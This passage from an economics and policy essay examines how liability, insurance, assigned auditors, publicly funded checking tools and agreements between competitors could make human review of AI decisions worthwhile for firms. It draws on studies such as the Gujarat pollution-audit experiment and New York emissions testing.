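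**A minimum review time** would stop a firm from meeting its duty with a 1.2-second signature, and an inspector can check it against logs and payroll records. If an insurer reports 50,000 reviews in a month and paid reviewers for 500 hours, the average review can't have taken more than 36 seconds. But more time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. Reviewers in the Microsoft study spent nearly four minutes on each review and still missed almost half of the errors.

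A high minimum review time would also penalise firms that use better tools. If software that links each claim to its source lets a reviewer check a decision as well in one minute as in three, a three-minute rule wastes $2 per decision and gives the firm no reason to buy the software. A low minimum, set just above the time it takes to open and read the file, avoids most of this waste. Firms with faster reviewers could qualify for an exemption by passing a test that includes deliberately planted errors.

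The firm shouldn't choose the seeded errors alone, since it gains from making them obvious. A market surveillance authority could keep a secret stock of past AI mistakes from many firms and send each firm a selection. That would give small firms a test they couldn't afford to design, and would let the authority compare competing firms on the same errors.

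## Liability, insurance, independent auditors and agreements between competitors

The invented firm loses 60 cents on every decision that a person reviews. A law can require the reviews, but an inspector then has to tell a real review from a quick click. Lawmakers, insurers, customers and rivals can also remove this loss, so that the firm can afford to review decisions without being ordered to.

| Arrangement | What would let the invented firm afford full review |
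|---|---|
| Liability | An error costs it $250 instead of $200 |
| Insurance | Its premium falls by more than 60 cents per decision if it reviews |
| Independent auditors | Customers trust a certificate of review and pay over 60 cents more for it |
| Publicly funded tools | A review costs less than $2.40 instead of $3.00 |
| Agreement between competitors | Every rival spends the 60 cents too |

### Liability

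Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its errors cause, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes define reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the average harm it would prevent. Review at the invented firm costs $3 and prevents $12 of harm, so skipping it is negligent by this test.

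The table gives the firm's cost per decision if every victim sues and receives full compensation. It assumes that a ten-second approval catches nothing.

| Rule | No review | Ten-second approval | Three-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $4.10 | $4.27 | $4.70 |
| Strict liability | $20.10 | $20.27 | $11.10 |
| Negligence, court sees through token review | $20.10 | $20.27 | $4.70 |
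| Negligence, court accepts token review | $20.10 | $4.27 | $4.70 |

Negligence has the same weakness as a legal duty to review, because it fails if a court mistakes a reviewer's signature for a real check. Strict liability avoids this, since the court doesn't need to ask how the firm checked. It also gives the firm a reason to reduce the errors its reviewers miss, for which a careful firm would owe victims nothing under negligence.

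In practice most victims don't sue. Under strict liability, the invented firm would still review if one victim in 16 collected full damages. Under negligence, one in 26 would be enough, because a firm that reviews escapes all claims. Real rates can be even lower. Cigna, for example, expected 5% of patients to appeal its bulk refusals. If 5% of the invented firm's victims collected under strict liability, an error would cost the firm an average of $240, just short of the $250 needed for review to pay.

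Many victims can't trace the harm. A borrower may not know that a loan refusal was a mistake, or that software made the decision. Few lawyers will take a case worth $800, though victims with similar claims can sometimes sue as a group. Courts could make up for the missing claims by raising damages. If only 5% of victims collect, awards slightly above $1,000 would be enough to make the hypothetical firm use human review.

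As AI improves, liability becomes a less reliable incentive for human review. At an error rate of 0.2%, the most useful form of review covers only the riskiest tenth of decisions, and it pays for itself once an error costs the firm $357. For liability to impose that cost on average, one victim in five would have to collect compensation.

Liability also fails when a firm is too poor to pay. Suppose one decision in a million does $10 million of harm, and reviewers catch 60% of such errors. If review costs $3 per decision, it prevents twice that much harm on average. But a firm with only $1 million in assets can lose at most $1 million, so review saves it only 60 cents per decision. A large company can limit its liability in the same way by placing risky work in a small subsidiary.

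Some of the best evidence on how liability affects checking comes from medicine. Frakes and Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), used a rule in American law that bars soldiers treated in military hospitals from suing for negligence but lets their families sue. They estimated that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors therefore seem to provide more care when they can be sued, but some of that extra care may be of little use.

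### Making the AI's developer or its user pay

When a hospital relies on another company's AI, either the hospital or the company could have to pay for a mistake. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that may harm the patient. An AI system recommends one of the two, but some of its recommendations are hallucinations, which are right only by chance. The expert can pay for a check that exposes some of them.

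If the expert is liable, the expert bears the full cost of a mistake and checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer then has no reason to make the AI more accurate. Buyers can't see how much it invested in accuracy, so they won't pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it does invest, up to the point where a further gain in reliability costs

probability that the risky choice is harmful × harm ÷ 2

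The division by two reflects the assumption that a hallucination recommends the risky treatment half the time. If experts check and expose a share of the hallucinations, the developer's gain from investing in a better product falls by that share. In the paper's numerical illustration, checks expose 80% of hallucinations and so reduce the gain by 80%. Better human checking can therefore make the AI worse by weakening the developer's incentive to improve it.

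With the illustration's values, a liable expert who receives a recommendation for the risky treatment checks it if the AI is right between 57% and 95% of the time, and trusts the AI above that. When the developer is liable, the expert never checks. Making the expert liable produces the larger total benefit if the AI, before any extra investment, is right less than about 83% of the time. Above that, making the developer liable is better, because the developer's investment is worth more than the expert's checks. The best liability rule may therefore change as the AI improves.

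These results change if experts care a lot about their reputations. Some then check the AI's output even though the developer would pay the damages. Others avoid using the AI because they know they wouldn't check its output, and a mistake would hurt their reputations.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay only if the expert checked. This encourages experts to check mainly to shift the damages to the developer, and a court must be able to establish that the check took place, which is difficult because checks are easy to fake. If the AI is good enough that experts don't bother to check, the developer escapes liability and stops investing. Splitting the damages between the developer and the expert is a compromise, because a larger share for the expert leads the expert to check more and the developer to invest less.

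The conflict disappears if buyers can see how accurate the AI is. The developer can then charge more for a better product, and making the expert liable gives both the developer and the expert the right incentives. A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output, and De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit a company to investing in its product.

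The model has one developer and one expert, and it is not based on data. Its argument for making users liable also assumes they can pay. For cases where they can't, the paper cites earlier work by Hay and Spier, which found that making the manufacturer cover the shortfall may be desirable.

### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, as long as it controls the software. In technically complex cases, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect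 caused the harm, and the manufacturer then has to show otherwise.

A victim still has to show that the product was defective, which means roughly that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A medical AI system that is wrong in 2% of cases isn't necessarily defective, particularly if doctors are wrong more often. Courts will have to decide what error rate makes such a system defective.

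The directive would barely affect the invented firm, because it covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as those from a wrongly refused loan. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. Contracts can decide who bears such losses, and ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves them with the customer.

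The directive makes manufacturers, but not the hospitals that use their products, strictly liable for physical harm. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, this encourages manufacturers to invest in accuracy but can lead users to check less. Hospitals are still liable for negligence under ordinary law, which preserves some of their incentive to check, provided courts can recognise a token review.

Each member state must write the directive into its own law. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria was late, and Januschewsky found on 4 December that its government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament. A directive generally can't impose duties on private companies until national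 law does, so Austrian victims may have to wait for its protection.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, which would have eased the burden of proof for a wider range of harm, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new liability law. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. A Green member, Kim van Sparrentak, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. The revised product liability rules already treat AI much like a charger when someone gets hurt. The larger gap is in decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, where people can lose money or opportunities because of an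 error.

### Insurance

Insurers could reward review by charging lower premiums. If the invented firm were strictly liable and every victim were compensated, it would pay victims an average of $16.00 per decision without review and $6.40 with it. An insurer that could tell the two cases apart could charge $9.60 less for each reviewed decision, which is over three times the cost of the review.

Suppose the insurer can't tell which firms review, and charges them all the same premium. Insurance then weakens the incentive to review. The firm no longer pays victims itself, so review again saves it only $2.40, and it stops reviewing. A deductible, the part of each claim that the firm pays, can restore the incentive. It has to be just over $50 if every victim claims, and just over $200 if one in four does.

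The insurer can also test the firm's reviewers with seeded errors, at a cost of about $240 in the earlier example. An insurer loses money if it overestimates the reviewers, unlike an auditor whom the firm pays for a certificate. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, likewise sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured.

Insurance against cyberattacks is a less encouraging precedent. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) found that it had done little so far to improve customers' security. Cyber insurance is probably a closer parallel to AI than boiler insurance is, because a flaw in widely used software can affect thousands of customers at once. If a bad update to one AI model costs 10,000 firms $100,000 each, their insurers face $1 billion in claims.

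That risk helps explain why some insurers have been withdrawing. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release addressed to insurance brokers, warned that the new liability law could leave gaps in businesses' existing cover.

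When an insurer excludes losses caused by AI, the firm using the AI bears them, so a firm with enough assets has more reason to review the AI's output. If the firm has few assets, the victims go unpaid. Governments could require AI users to carry insurance, as they do with drivers, but only if insurers are willing to sell it.

Other insurers have created policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did at first. The *Financial Times* gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own standard and sells insurance for them.

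These insurers examine how the AI performs, and some look at the controls around it. None appears to have published a premium that falls as human reviewers catch more errors. Armilla's policy also rewards stability more than accuracy, since a chatbot that had always been right 85% of the time wouldn't trigger a payment. Catalini and colleagues expect a much larger market, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service", in which companies compete on how well they can guarantee the results of AI work. To price such guarantees, insurers would need records of AI errors and of the share that reviewers catch, which few firms keep.

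### When firms choose their own auditors

Independent auditors could tell customers, insurers and courts which firms oversee their AI properly. But a firm that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Two pollution studies show how serious this problem is, and one also tested a solution.

In the western Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit an outside auditor's report every year. As safeguards, an audit firm can serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, each audit team can take at most 15 factories, and auditors who file false reports can lose their licence. The factories nevertheless reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

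Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator at 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
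- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them. Since the auditors were the same, this suggests that the incentives made the difference.

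The factories in the new system then polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The worst polluters had the most reason to clean up, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10% when it was just above the limit.

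The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one achieved. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, since an auditor with higher pay and no threat of remeasurement could keep the money without reporting more accurately.

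The other study found that checkers were more lenient when they had more competition for the customers they checked. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price fixed by the state. Garages can't compete on the price of the test, but they can keep an owner's repair business by passing a car that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. For each additional rival within 0.2 miles, a garage passed roughly one more in every hundred cars that should have failed.

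Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, in case garages in busy areas see cleaner cars. They also looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so can't lose customers to a rival. Those garages didn't become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. New garages, which needed customers most, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

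State supervision didn't prevent this. In 2010 alone, New York inspected every garage at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Tighter standards don't guarantee real improvement either. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when emissions limits changed, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the new limits took effect.

The New York study is more direct evidence that competition weakens checking than any recorded case involving AI, though it isn't an experiment and the effect of each extra rival is small. Because it covers garages that compete to sell checks, rather than firms that save money by skipping them, it is a better guide to a market for AI auditors than to the firms they would audit.

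### Auditors for AI

Several proposals for AI auditing would recreate the New York market. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) suggests that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Competition would reward regulators that find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to meet its targets. New York's garages were also licensed, so the proposal depends on whether a government can measure the quality of oversight well enough to catch a lenient regulator before it attracts customers.

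A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed giving AI developers a defence in some injury lawsuits if an approved private organisation had certified them. If developers could choose a lenient certifier, they would escape liability as well as scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, the providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves. Where the Act calls for an outside assessor, the provider can generally choose which one.

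The Gujarat experiment suggests a different design, in which every firm pays into a fund and an authority assigns the auditors. Suppose an audit of a firm's reviewers costs $10,000 a year, and repeating a fifth of the work adds $2,000. The total comes to 12 cents per assessment for a firm that sells 100,000 loan assessments a year, and $2.40 for one that sells 5,000. In the earlier example, up to $4.20 per decision was available for a trusted certificate, so even the small firm could afford the audit if customers trusted the result.

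Repeating an AI audit should be easier than remeasuring pollution, because a factory's emissions can change between visits, while a second AI auditor can examine the same logged decisions and seeded errors. Judging whether the decisions were correct is harder, because two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a lender should have approved a loan. Paying them for agreement could therefore teach them to guess each other's opinion.

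An audit also needs to have consequences for the firm being audited. The worst polluters in Gujarat cleaned up because a regulator could shut them down. If an audit found that an AI firm's reviewers caught only 5% of errors, and no customer, insurer or regulator acted on the finding, the firm would have little reason to change.

### Publicly funded checking tools

Catalini and two colleagues want governments to treat the means of checking AI as a public good, something that benefits many people but that no single firm has enough reason to pay for. One of them, Jane Wu, gives shared benchmarks, audit trails and incident registries as examples in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026), a set of slides for a California state senator's town hall.

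A collection of 10,000 past AI mistakes for testing reviewers would cost $50,000, at $5 per example. That is expensive for one small lender, but 500 lenders sharing the collection would pay $100 each. A registry of incidents would help insurers set premiums and help courts decide what reasonable care requires. Public accuracy tests would let buyers see which AI is better, and in De Chiara and colleagues' model, being able to see this makes it safe to hold users liable.

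Tools that speed up each check could achieve even more. The invented firm would voluntarily review every decision if software cut the time per check from three minutes to just under 2 minutes 24 seconds without lowering the catch rate. At an error rate of 0.2%, it would review the riskiest tenth once each check took less than about 1 minute 41 seconds. A public grant for better review software could therefore protect borrowers without relying on lawsuits, insurance premiums or inspectors.

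Public tools can become less useful, though. AI developers can train their models on published tests, which raises scores more than ability, and reviewers can learn to recognise old seeded errors. The organisation in charge would have to pay to replace the tests and seeded errors regularly.

How a government raises the money also affects welfare. In an example with two industries, Pinter finds that a small charge on the AI computing capacity that firms install in one industry raises welfare, while a charge on capacity in the other lowers it. This is because a change in AI investment in one industry changes prices in the other, which changes the incentives of the AI agents there.

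### Agreements between competitors

An agreement on human review among all the firms that sell loan assessments could have the same effect as a law requiring it, since no firm would lose customers by paying the extra 60 cents. Firms might want such an agreement because their staff care about borrowers, or because a scandal at one firm would drive customers away from all of them.

The agreement is fragile because each member can save 60 cents per decision by secretly stopping human oversight. The members therefore need auditors to check that everyone complies. A new firm that never signed can also undercut them all.

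An agreement between competitors to review AI output may also be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on terms that raise prices. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled on an engineering society's ban on its members competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The court rejected this defence, holding that American antitrust law does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. An agreement to review AI output differs from one on prices, but defending it on the grounds that price competition leads to unsafe work would closely resemble the society's argument.

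EU law is somewhat more flexible. It permits an agreement that improves a product if customers receive a fair share of the benefit and the agreement restricts competition no more than necessary. If lenders pay 60 cents more and avoid $4.80 in losses, the firms have a reasonable case. The benefit to loan applicants would be harder to count, because they aren't the firms' customers.

Authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. AI firms could misuse a joint standard in the same way. If they all agreed to review for three minutes, for example, they would also be agreeing not to compete by offering five.

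The question has already reached an American court, though in a case about developing AI rather than using it. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

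For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about such exemptions. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could shelter agreements like the German carmakers', whereas regulators who issue guidance can say what is allowed and still punish the rest.

An agreement between competitors on a standard for reviewing AI output should be easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to slow down, because it lets each firm sell as much as it likes. A slowdown limits what companies produce, which is one of the main things antitrust law exists to prevent. The legal risk is lower still if firms agree only on how to measure the catch rate, and each firm publishes its results and decides for itself how much to review. Firms can also ask the US Department of Justice for its view of a plan before they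 carry it out.

The loan-assessment firms could also lobby together for a law requiring every firm to carry out human review, including new firms that would never have signed an agreement. American antitrust law generally protects firms that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would raise their rivals' costs.
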